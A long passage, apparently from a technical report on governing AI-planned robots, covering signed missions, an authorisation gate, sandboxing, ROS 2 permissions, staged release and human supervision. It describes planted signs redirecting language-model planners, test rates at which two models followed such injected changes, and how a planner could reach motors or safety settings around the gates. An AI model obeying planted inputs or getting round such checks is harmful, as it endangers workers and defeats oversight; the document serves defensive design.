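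| SafeGate | A program, using hazards a model found | Before and after each action | The model overlooks a hazard |
| Governance layer | A program, using rules people wrote | Throughout each action | Nobody wrote the rule, or the sensors miss the change |

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and an engineer can find out which rule let a bad request through. They are also fast. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, checking a request took less than a microsecond, and they expect the messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds. RoboGuard, by contrast, has to query a language model whenever it writes new rules.

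Fixed rules cover only what somebody has thought of. A language model can recognise that a particular cleaning product shouldn't go next to food, even if nobody has written a rule about it. When language models were the only judges in Obi and colleagues' test, they caught every unsafe task but blocked too many safe ones to be useful. The test used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may block fewer safe tasks. AutoRT's judge both allowed some unsafe tasks and blocked some safe ones. A judge can also miss the same problems as the planner, especially if both are the same model with different prompts.

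The safest arrangement is for fixed rules to decide what the robot may do and refuse everything else, while a second model may add restrictions or ask a person, but never approve something the rules forbid. If the model is wrong, it then causes a delay or misses a hazard that the rules would have missed anyway. Like needless stops, needless questions still do harm, because a supervisor who gets too many will start approving without reading. In a warehouse with a barcode on every tote, the rules can do nearly all the checking and the model rarely needs to intervene. A hospital ward has more unlabelled objects and more depends on the individual patient, so it needs the model's judgement more often.

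None of these checks can detect an order given under someone else's name. If a lorry driver enters a request as the shift leader, the tote, the bench and the barcode will all match. Detecting the false order requires proof of who gave it, such as a signed mission.

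## Deciding whose orders a robot obeys

A hospital robot is carrying a package from Desk A to Room 101 when its camera picks up a sign saying that deliveries now go to Room 103. The planner changes the route, and the robot reaches Room 103 without hitting anyone or breaking its speed limit, so no safety function stops it. But the person who ordered the delivery had approved only Room 101.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, use this example to separate safety from authorisation. The robot needs a separate check for each, because an unapproved action can be safe and an approved action can become unsafe when someone steps into the corridor. To check authorisation, the robot needs to know who may give orders and exactly what they approved.

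### Roles and logins

People who work with a robot don't all need the same powers. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes two roles for people who work with Spot, a four-legged inspection robot. An administrator can configure the robot, while a user can only operate it, for example by driving it or sending it somewhere. In the warehouse, the shift leader might be allowed to order deliveries but not to redraw the tote robot's lane. Someone who stole the shift leader's password could then misdirect totes but couldn't let the robot onto the packers' walkway.

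Authentication checks that whoever gives an order is who they claim to be. Spot's passwords must have at least 12 characters, and each account allows six login attempts a minute, or 8,640 a day, which is far too few to guess a random password of that length. The fleet software from Spot's maker also offers temporary accounts that expire at a set time, which would suit a visiting technician.

Many industrial arms use a key to select the operating mode. According to ANSI, the American standards body, ISO 10218-1 calls for a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, though access codes can replace it. A key or shared code doesn't identify the person using it, so if six people use the same one, no record can show which of them changed the mode. A spoken order is even weaker evidence of authority, because a lorry driver can say the same words as the shift leader.

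### One point of control

Two people authorized to control the same robot can endanger each other. Suppose a technician is inside a robot arm's cell, teaching it a new movement, when a colleague in the control room starts the next job. A single-point-of-control rule prevents this by letting only one station command movement at a time, though the emergency stops must keep working everywhere. According to IDEC, which makes industrial switches, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a new clause on local control, remote control and single point of control.

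The old way to keep control of a robot is to carry its teach pendant, the handheld control unit. Programmers should take the pendant through the gate with them so that nobody else can take over the robot, according to ManualsOnline's *Safety, Operation Panel, Teach Pendant*, a copy of a Hyundai robot manual.

Boston Dynamics' Spot robot uses software to control which program can command it. *Lease Service* describes a lease, a numbered token that a program must hold to command the robot. Only one program can own a given lease at a time, and it must keep sending signals to show it is still active. If the signals stop for too long, another program may take the lease. A program can also seize a lease that is in use, but the company says only a person who knows what they are taking control from should do this. Each new lease has a higher number, so if a tablet holding lease 5 loses control to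 a program with lease 6, the robot rejects any late commands from the tablet.

A lease settles which program is in control. It doesn't show that anyone approved the delivery that the program is about to make.

### A signed mission

AuthGuard-R records that approval in a mission, a structured description of one assigned task. An ordinary sentence would be a poor substitute because it leaves so much out and because, as *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) points out, two wordings of the same request can make a robot behave differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends translating instructions into named resources, permitted operations, limits and expiry times that a machine can enforce.

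In AuthGuard-R, a program called the mission compiler does the translating. It may use a language model to suggest entries, but fixed checks must pass and the operator must confirm the result. If "the office" could mean two rooms, the operator has to choose one. A mission for the tote robot might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission number | 2291 |
| Robot | Tote robot 7 |
| Issuer | Shift leader |
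| Description | "Bring tote 417 to packing bench 3" |
| Actions | Drive, pick, place |
| Objects | Tote 417 |
| Regions | Storage zone, marked lane, packing zone; final destination bench 3 |
| Limits | 1.2 m/s; one pick and one place |
| Conditions | Pick only with an empty gripper; place only after scanning the code on bench 3 |
| Expiry | 14:30 today |
| One-time number | A random number that no other mission has |
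| Approval | Shift leader; also the site manager for any restricted area |
| Format version | 1 |

The shift leader then signs the mission with a private key, a secret number that could be stored on a smart card. A program reduces the mission to a hash, a kind of checksum that is practically impossible to fake, and the key turns the hash into a signature. The robot has the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. If an intruder changes "bench 3" to "bench 4" in the mission, the signature no longer matches.

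The description is only for people to read. The gate enforces the other fields, so how a planner interprets the description doesn't change what the gate allows.

### What counts as an authorised action

Let Π_M(s, t) be the set of actions that mission M permits when the robot and its surroundings are in state s at time t. An action a is authorised if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

A sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ is authorised if every action aᵢ is in Π_M(sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ), where sᵢ₋₁ is the state just before aᵢ.

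The definition depends on the state because an action can be authorised at one moment but not the next. Picking up tote 417 is authorised while it is in the rack but not after it has been delivered, so a robot that then took it back to the rack would be acting without approval. An action must also satisfy every field. If the shift leader would accept either bench 3 or bench 4, the mission must list both as options before anyone signs it, because the planner can't add an alternative later.

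### Where each input came from

The false sign in the hospital reached the planner through the camera, without anyone logging in as the operator. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that as robots rely more on camera images, retrieved documents and stored memories, an attacker may not need to control the authenticated user.

Chepuri and Srivastava label every value with its source, which can be an operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model output. Each field of the mission has a list of sources that may set it. Only an operator or supervisor can set the destination, while a trusted sensor can update the robot's position. The camera can report the text on a sign, but that report can't change the destination. The software around the model attaches the labels, because a manipulated model might describe a sign as an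 order.

A label records where a value came from but not whether it is true, so the robot ignores an honest notice that bench 3 is closed just as it ignores a forged one. This protection against forgery causes a delay when the bench really is closed, because the robot has to wait until the shift leader signs a new version of the mission that names bench 4.

### The authorisation gate

AuthGuard-R puts a gate between the planner and the robot's controls. It first converts each proposed action into a standard form, then lets it through only if all of these are true:

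1. The signature fits the mission, and the certificate linking the key to the signer is valid.
2. The mission has every required field and has not expired.
3. The mission is still active in a registry of completed, revoked and current missions.
4. The mission names this robot.
5. The action is in Π_M(s, t).
6. Everyone whose approval the action requires has given it.

Suppose a sign leads the planner to propose placing tote 417 on bench 4. The mission is valid, but the action fails the fifth check, and the gate returns a reason that staff can read. Yesterday's mission would fail the third check if somebody sent it again. The fourth check matters because two robots may accept the same command but differ greatly in strength, and a mission for a small cart shouldn't move a heavy arm.

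An independent safety gate must also accept the action before the robot carries it out. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that every action passing both gates is authorised and safe, provided nobody can forge signatures, both gates work correctly and the robot's information about its state is right.

If the authorisation gate crashes, the robot must not fall back on the planner's raw commands. AuthGuard-R then rejects ordinary actions and still allows only a short list of pre-approved emergency actions, such as releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position. A stop command should not need a signature. Someone could misuse the stop button to delay deliveries, but requiring a password to stop the robot would do far more harm.

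### A log that shows tampering

The gate records every decision, including rejections, and links each entry to the one before:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, mission, i, aᵢ, sᵢ, tᵢ, dᵢ, eᵢ)

H is the hash function, dᵢ is the decision, and eᵢ is a hash of the evidence, such as the source labels and the reason for a rejection. If someone later changes entry 40 from "rejected" to "accepted", its hash no longer matches the one built into entry 41.

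A careful forger could recalculate every later entry, or delete the log and start another. The gate therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. If it does this once an hour, a forger can rewrite up to an hour of history without detection. The log also can't show that an entry was false when a compromised gate wrote it.

### The preliminary test

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone let all 11 through, as intended. Together, the two gates blocked all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test.

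They then ran 240 trials in which untrusted input tried to change a signed mission. The planners were two small language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The trials covered six kinds of change, such as a different destination, a different object or a value above a limit.

| Planner | Trials | Planner followed the change | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 (19%) | 23 |
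| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 (72%) | 86 |
| Total | 240 | 109 (45%) | 109 |

Switching the planner from one model to the other nearly quadrupled the number of unauthorised proposals. Even the more resistant model was easy to mislead about objects, since 17 of its 23 deviations involved the wrong one. Larger or newer planners may do better, but an employer who relied on the planner's judgement would have to retest it after every change of model.

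The gate's perfect score is not very surprising, because the gate compares a proposed bench with the signed bench, and repeating a trial gives the same result. The 109 rejections mainly show that the program works as designed. The test included too few legitimate actions to show how often the gate would obstruct honest work, since accepting all seven is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 35%.

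The tests also covered only proposed actions written as data. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected the gate to a full simulator or to a working loop in ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. In such a loop, the gate would have to handle long plans, replanning after something changes, and feedback from the motors.

In one early trial, the planner proposed a return to base, which the mission should have allowed only when the battery was low. The gate accepted the action because nobody had written that condition into the mission. With the condition included, the gate rejected the same action.

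### What a valid signature can't fix

A mission can be too broad because it lacks a condition, or because a broad mission is more convenient to sign. If the tote robot makes 200 deliveries a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, the shift leader spends about 67 minutes a day signing. To save time, the shift leader might sign one mission each morning for any tote with an open order and any packing bench. Like the open-order check on plans, that mission would allow 720 possible deliveries, 660 of them to the wrong bench. The warehouse's order system could instead sign a narrow mission for each order, which would save the shift leader's time but make the order system a much more attractive target for attackers.

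The gate also relies on sensor data. If the camera software misreads a label, the wrong tote will appear to match the mission, so the robot still needs the barcode and weight checks of a task contract. The same problem arises if the software records the robot as being in Room 101 when it is in Room 103.

A thief with a stolen credential can produce a valid signature. Employers can make theft harder by keeping the private key in a card that never reveals it, though a thief can still use an unlocked terminal. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for credentials that let software agents act for a user, requires a biometric check of the user before the key signs anything. Like a mission, the credential specifies the user, the task, its scope and how long it is valid, which limits what a thief can do with an old one.

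A dishonest insider can give a robot orders without stealing anything. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest requiring more signatures as the risk rises. Ordinary driving would need one, a restricted area two, and hazardous materials a set number from a larger group, such as three of five managers. An insider would then have to deceive or recruit colleagues. But the extra signatures add only delay if those colleagues approve whatever appears on their screens.

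### Takeover through networks and fleet software

All of this assumes that commands pass through the gate. An intruder who can send commands directly to the controls behind the gate does not need a mission, and Chepuri and Srivastava exclude that case from their proofs.

Makers and official bodies have disclosed several weaknesses of this general kind in 2026. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, reported a flaw that could let someone on the same network take over an arm's controller without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the company fixed it in a software update. The attack works only if the customer has switched on a particular network service, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone publicly exploiting the flaw when it was disclosed, according to TechRadar. CISA's *Robot Motion Servers*, a 2020 alert, had already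 warned that robots from many makers did too little to verify that the data they received was genuine.

Cloud services can expose many robots to attack at once. The maker of Yarbo yard robots built fixed login details into its software, and an attacker who extracted them could potentially send commands to the whole fleet, according to CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026).

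Fleet managers, the programs that assign work to mobile robots, carry a similar risk. Rockwell Automation's *OTTO® Fleet Manager* (2026) disclosed in August that the program had stored passwords with too little protection. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75112* (2026) explains that someone who obtained an unencrypted backup could recover them more easily. Limiting login attempts does not prevent this, because the thief guesses the passwords on another computer. Rockwell found the weakness in its own testing, has corrected it and reports no known exploitation.

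These disclosures show that takeover was possible, but not how often it happens. They also suggest keeping the signing keys with operators rather than in the fleet manager, where an intruder could use them to sign any mission. If the fleet manager only passes on missions that operators have signed, an intruder there can delay or withhold deliveries but can't invent one. Keeping robots on a separate network, which the next section covers, also reduces the number of people who could reach the fleet manager.

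### Signed software, device identity and revoked keys

An intruder who can replace the robot's software can remove the gate. Makers guard against this by signing their software, much as an operator signs a mission. The Spot robot checks the signature on every update before installing it, and checks its software again each time it starts. If a check fails, the robot will not operate. The customer chooses when to install an update, and if the installation is interrupted, the robot returns to the previous version. Robots should also reject old releases with known flaws, since those releases still have valid signatures.

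This arrangement depends heavily on the maker keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can write software that every robot will accept. Boston Dynamics says it keeps the keys for Spot's startup software in a dedicated hardware module and never gives them to suppliers. However, the company doesn't sign the programs that customers' administrators can add to its fleet server.

Each robot also needs its own identity. Spot units have individual encryption keys, protected by a security chip, so an intruder who extracts the data from one robot can't use its key on another. A login token from one Spot doesn't work on another either. If every copy of a product has the same login details, one leak exposes all the machines, and the maker can't cancel the leaked details without changing them for every customer.

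Revoking (cancelling) a key affects a robot only once the robot receives the revocation. Suppose someone steals the shift leader's card at 9:40 and the employer revokes it at 10:00. The employer must also cancel any missions signed in those twenty minutes. A robot out of network contact won't receive either message and will keep accepting the thief's orders. Short-lived credentials limit the damage. Spot gives approved add-on devices tokens that last 12 hours, and 15-minute tokens would leave a thief much less time. But a 15-minute failure of the server that renews them would then lock out every legitimate device.

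A maker may also sign an update that makes the robot behave worse. The signature on a retrained controller proves which company released it and that nobody has altered it since, but not how the robot will behave. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) argues that a new version of a robot's skill should pass a compatibility check before it replaces the old one, and that the operator should be able to restore the old version if the new one fails in use.

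## Sandboxes for testing and running robot software

The maker's signature on a retrained controller doesn't show how the controller will make the tote robot behave, so engineers have to test it where its mistakes do little harm. They use three kinds of sandbox: a simulated warehouse, a restricted software environment on the robot's own computer, and a fenced area of floor.

| Sandbox | What it contains | What can get out |
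|---|---|---|
| Simulated workplace | All physical movement, so a virtual robot can hit a virtual packer | Wrong conclusions about the real robot, and commands if the test computer can reach one |
| Software environment on the robot | A program's access to memory, files, networks and motors | Every action the program may request, because the robot still carries it out |
| Fenced area | The robot's body and whatever it is holding | Network messages, and goods that leave on a conveyor or cart |

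A robot being tested in a real workplace needs both a fence and a software sandbox. Mint reports that Agility's humanoids at an auto-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The cage would not contain an error such as putting the wrong part in a tote, because the tote leaves the cage.

### How well a simulator predicts real work

A simulator computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings respond to each command. Engineers can use one to block the tote robot's lane a thousand times overnight without moving a real pallet. Simulation can also reveal ordinary mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI models write for robots, describes a case in which an arm manufacturer's simulator revealed targets the arm couldn't reach and a wrong release height for a suction gripper. Checks of the code alone had missed such errors.

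A robot's success rate in simulation can differ considerably from its real one. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, programs for eight tasks succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials but 62 of 80 real ones, so failures more than doubled. *SimFoundry* (2026) found a larger gap in the opposite direction. The learned controller π0 stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones, and another, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 40% of real trials and no simulated ones.

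Simulators are better at ranking controllers than at predicting their success rates. In *SimFoundry*'s dish-stacking test, the simulator never ranked a controller above one that did better in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that generates video of what would happen next. Li and colleagues found that its scores for eight controllers had a correlation of 0.989 with their real-world scores, where 1 would be perfect. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. An engineer can therefore use a simulator to choose between two versions of a controller, but shouldn't expect the winner to succeed as often on the warehouse floor as it did in simulation. These studies also measured how well robots did their tasks, and a simulator that ranks controllers well by success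 may rank them badly by how often they leave the task.

A checker program usually decides whether each simulated run succeeded, and it can be wrong. Li and colleagues report that an audit of seven simulation benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a checker that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. For the tote robot, a checker that only checks that tote 417 is on bench 3 would pass a run in which the robot drove down the packers' walkway. The checker has to test all five bounds of the assigned task.

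### Six stages of release

A new version of the tote robot's controller might go through these stages. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simulator reproduces the real robot's measured braking distances | The virtual robot stays within its task for 10,000 deliveries, 1,000 of them with a blocked lane or a damaged label |
| Replay of recorded data | The recordings cover every shift and include nothing from the training data | Engineers have found a harmless reason for every difference from what the robot really did |
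| Running without authority over the motors | A test confirms that the new version can't send motor commands | Two weeks pass with no proposal outside the task and no late reply |
| Fenced pilot | The stops, scanner and gate interlock have passed their tests | The robot makes 3,000 deliveries without leaving its task |
| Limited shift | A trained supervisor is present and staff can restore the old version | One robot makes 3,000 more deliveries by day, with people nearby, without leaving its task |
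| Full use | Tests have covered every lane and shift the robot will work | Staff withdraw the version after any serious departure, and repeat earlier stages if the software, gripper or floor plan changes |

In replay, engineers feed the new version of the software the orders and sensor data from a past shift and log what it would have done. But the recorded data doesn't change in response to the new version's choices. If the new version steers left where the robot originally drove straight, the next image still shows the view from the straight path.

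Testing a controller by replaying recordings can hide a dangerous fault, as *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed with a motorised endoscope. An AI coding agent used recordings of two other tasks to build a controller that had to aim the endoscope at an opening and then advance. In replay, the controller signalled to advance more often when the aim was good, as intended. On the real device, in a laboratory model, it failed all 16 attempts, and each one needed an emergency stop. The first lunge typically came after 0.15 seconds, too soon for anyone to press a button. An endoscope is very different from a warehouse robot, but any controller whose movements change what its camera sees can have the same problem.

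In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the old version drives the robot while the new one receives the same live data but only logs its commands. This tests the new version on the robot's own computer, with real delays and real labels. It shares replay's main weakness, because the old version's movements still determine what the camera records next.

The fenced pilot is the first stage in which the new version moves the real robot. The warehouse might close off one aisle and a packing bench at night. Nobody is inside the fence, so the pilot doesn't show how the robot behaves around people. The limited shift therefore needs its own count of deliveries.

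Staff also need to be sure that the version they release is the one they tested. Li and colleagues describe a system in a physics laboratory that blocks any command without a token tied to the command's exact contents. The system issues the token after the script has run within set limits in a simulator or an operator has approved the script. A warehouse could set its robots to reject any controller without a similar token from the previous stage.

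### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose the robot has a chance p of leaving its task on each delivery. If the deliveries are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule also gives the 1.25% limit mentioned earlier for 240 runs without a collision. After 3,000 clean deliveries, the bound is 1 in 1,000. One robot making 200 deliveries a day needs 15 days to make that many.

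A bound of 1 departure from the task per 1,000 deliveries is weak for a large fleet. At that rate, fifty robots making a total of 10,000 deliveries a day would leave their task ten times a day. To support a bound of one in a million, the whole fleet would have to run for 300 days without a departure.

If the robot leaves its task once during the pilot, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the robot needs about 4,700 deliveries in total to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. Engineers will probably fix the fault instead, but the repaired controller is a new version, so its count should restart from zero. A version chosen because it did best in testing also needs a new count. In one simulation study that Li and colleagues cite, choosing the best of 27 noisy evaluations overstated the winner's success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

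The bound applies only to conditions like those in the pilot. Li and colleagues mention a robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but in none of 8 from the same starting positions after someone reorganised the laboratory. A pilot also reveals little about how a robot would perform on a busy night shift if its deliveries are too alike, such as 3,000 trips with the same tote along the same lane in good light.

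Rare situations are the hardest to cover. If a pallet blocks the tote robot's lane once in 500 deliveries, a pilot of 3,000 will include about six blocked lanes. Even if the robot stays out of the packers' walkway all six times, it could still take that route in up to 39% of such cases, at 95% confidence. (This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few runs.) Engineers can lower that bound to 1% by blocking the lane on purpose 300 times, if the robot stays out of the walkway every time.

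A clean record is also weaker evidence if some departures go unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the warehouse notices only half of all departures, 3,000 apparently clean deliveries support an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the departure rate. An AI model watching video may be unreliable for this purpose. Li and colleagues describe one that judged 61 of 101 failed runs to be successes. Barcode scans at the bench and a separate record of the robot's position would be more dependable.

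Simulation can reduce the number of real trials engineers need to estimate an average success score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combined many simulated runs with a smaller set of trials carried out both in simulation and in reality. This saved over 25% of the real trials when the paired simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and over 20% at 0.59, but most of the real testing was still necessary.

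### Keeping the planner away from the motors

The software sandbox stays in place after testing because the planner can also make mistakes during normal operation. The robot's operating system runs each program in a process, which has its own memory and can access only the files, devices and networks that engineers allow. Engineers can block the planner's process from opening the connection to the motors. They can also limit its share of computing time, so that a planner stuck in a loop doesn't slow down the motion controller.

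A planner with a direct path to the drives could bypass the plan checks, the authorisation gate and the motion filter. A path to the safety settings would be worse, because the safety controller would then enforce whatever limits the planner had set. Indirect paths, such as a settings file that the planner can edit or a technician's password stored on the same computer, are easy to overlook.

In Ng and colleagues' endoscope experiments, the coding agent worked offline, and a separate program with its own safety limits ran only the controllers that a person had authorised.

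### Permissions for each component in ROS 2

ROS 2, the robot software framework, divides a robot's software into components called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, present tools for restricting who may use each topic. A component gets a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists its permissions. For the tote robot, the files might allow the following:

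| Component | May send | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposed actions | Missions, robot status |
| Authorisation gate | Approved actions, reasons for refusal | Missions, proposed actions, robot status |
| Motion controller | Proposed motions | Approved actions, robot status |
| Safety filter | Motor commands | Proposed motions, obstacle positions |

If the planner tries to send a motor command, the other components' messaging software checks the planner's permissions and rejects the command. The same checks can keep a new controller in shadow mode by allowing it to send only log entries.

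According to the ROS documentation, these security features are off by default. Even when they are on, a component with faulty security files still starts, without protection, unless engineers choose the "Enforce" setting. In a survey that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, 73% of respondents thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots from cyber-threats. Before a pilot, a technician should try to send a motor command from the planner's account and confirm that the motors don't move.

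Components that need different permissions also have to run in separate processes. ROS 2 can run several components in one process to save computing power, but White and Arguedas (2020), in *ROS 2 Security Enclaves*, warn that these components then share memory and credentials. A planner in the same process as the safety filter could use the filter's permission to command the motors. White and Arguedas also advise removing the private signing keys before copying the security files to a robot, because an intruder who found the keys there could sign new permissions.

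The tools can write a permissions file by observing a running robot. This saves a lot of work, but the file will also permit any connection that was open by mistake, so an engineer should review it.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2 security doesn't establish whether a message's contents match the robot's physical state. AuthGuard-R's source labels have the same limit.

### Network zones

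Permissions inside the robot don't protect the other machines on its network. IEC 62443 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 3-2 (IEC, 2020) requires designers to divide a system into zones and conduits (permitted routes for communication between zones), assess the risk for each, and set a target security level. It has separate headings for keeping business equipment, safety-related equipment and temporarily connected devices apart from the rest.

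In the warehouse, the order system could be in an office zone, the robots and fleet manager in a second zone, and the safety controllers in a third. Technicians' laptops would have their own zone because they also connect to other networks. If the planner runs in a distant data centre, its conduit should lead only to the authorisation gate. An intruder on an office computer could then send false orders through the order conduit, but the gate would reject any without a valid signature, and the intruder would have no route to the drives or the safety settings.

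The test computer also needs its own network zone. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let software agents reach real systems. The same mistake with a robot could move a real machine during a test that everyone believed was virtual. Simulators often use the same topics and message formats as the real robot so that engineers can run the same software on both. If the test computer is on the warehouse network, a command for the virtual tote robot may also reach the real one.

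Engineers should give the simulator separate keys as well as a separate network, so that a real robot rejects any simulator command that reaches it. Before starting the planner, a technician should try to contact a real robot from the test computer and confirm that the attempt fails. Permissions granted in the simulator shouldn't carry over to the real robot because, as Qin and colleagues note, an action that is acceptable in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot or need a person's approval. For example, pushing a pallet aside is harmless in simulation but could injure someone standing behind it on a real floor.

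## Human supervision of working robots

When a pallet blocks the tote robot's lane, the robot can stop and ask a supervisor whether it may go around the pallet. The supervisor can decide before the robot moves, watch the detour, or check a recording of it afterwards.

### Before, during and after an action

| Supervision | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
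| Approval before | The order, the proposed action and a camera image | As long as the robot can wait | Approve, refuse or change the action |
| Watching during | A live map, camera pictures and alerts | Seconds at most | Stop the robot or redirect it |
| Review after | The log, the recording and the barcode scans | Hours or days | Correct the delivery, change a rule or withdraw a software version |

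Of the three, only approval can prevent a mistake before the robot moves. The robot stands still until someone answers, so the supervisor has time to ask the packers to keep clear. But an approved action can still become unsafe a moment later.

A veto saves time by letting the machine go ahead unless somebody objects. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested this with simulated military drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. In one version, the software armed and fired each drone's weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The weapons would therefore fire even if the operator was busy with another drone and hadn't seen the request.

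A supervisor watching the robot sees what it is actually doing, but the robot keeps moving while the supervisor reacts, as it does before an emergency stop.

Reviewing a robot's actions afterward can catch mistakes that take time to do harm, but it can't prevent immediate harm. If a reviewer notices before a parcel ships that the robot took a tote of parts to the wrong bench, the customer won't receive the wrong parts. A reviewer who checks a random 20 of the day's 200 deliveries has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular mistake. Starting with deliveries that had an unusual weight or route should catch more mistakes.

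### Helping a robot from a distance

In remote assistance, a person answers a robot's query or gives it a waypoint to drive to while the robot does the driving, whereas in teleoperation the person steers. The European Union's rules for fully automated road vehicles allow a remote operator to assist a vehicle but not to drive it, according to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024).

Robots that restock Japanese convenience stores rely on teleoperation as a backup. About 60 workers in Manila monitor the robots in more than 300 stores, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

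Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that each person supervises up to 50 robots, which work by themselves 96% of the time. If the other 4% is a share of working time, 50 robots would need two people helping constantly, so the usual number per person is probably lower. With one robot per store and the staff spread evenly over three shifts, each person would have about 15 robots, and helping them would take 60% of the shift.

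Delay makes steering harder. Suppose the camera picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the operator's command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. At 1.2 m/s, the robot moves 0.48 m during these delays, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. The operator can drive more slowly or send waypoints, which leave the quick corrections to the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot that can cope with a slow connection can also cope with an inattentive operator, since in both cases it must work for a while without new instructions.

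The way a person gives help also affects how long other machines wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of helping automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. Waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they used a method called trajectory guidance. Waiting times rose with the number of requests.

A handover needs a clear moment at which control changes. The robot should stop first, so the operator can check the cameras and find out what it is holding. A control lease like the one on the Spot robot then stops the planner and the operator from both sending commands. When the operator hands control back, the task controller needs a new plan, as it does after a reset. An operator can also pick up the wrong tote, so the barcode check should apply to people as well.

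The European Union requires a machine to stop automatically if the connection fails while somebody is steering it remotely. The tote robot would then stand in the lane with its load until the connection returns or someone walks over.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again:

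robots per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one supervisor can handle an estimated 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other ten work.

In each 22-minute cycle, 11 robots need 11 × 2 = 22 minutes of help, so the supervisor is always busy, and the robots avoid waiting only if they ask for help at exactly two-minute intervals. If two ask at once, one stands idle for two minutes. The supervisor also has no time to check a robot that hasn't asked for help.

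Robots don't ask for help at regular intervals, so in the next table both times have the same averages as before but vary at random, following an exponential distribution. The supervisor helps the robots in the order they ask.

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Requests that find the supervisor busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 27% | 0.6 minutes |
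| 6 | 52% | 44% | 1.3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 2.2 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 robots, the average wait is more than twice as long as the help itself. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, that limit would allow eight robots.

Cummings and Mitchell also add the average waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If robots wait three minutes on average, the estimate falls from 11 to 20/(2 + 3) + 1 = 5.

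Estimates from other tasks vary widely. *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 in a simulated search task when the robots could plan for themselves and 1.66 when they could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight per person. The interaction times in *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, imply roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot. An employer should therefore measure both times with its own robots in its own building.

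Robots can wait a long time for help even when their operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robot arms learning manual tasks would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once. A literature review by Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that each additional vehicle per supervisor adds less to total output, until adding more reduces it.

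### When every robot asks at once

The table is based on the assumption that robots run into trouble independently, but a single event can stop many of them at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind, and some late answers added to the traffic jams.

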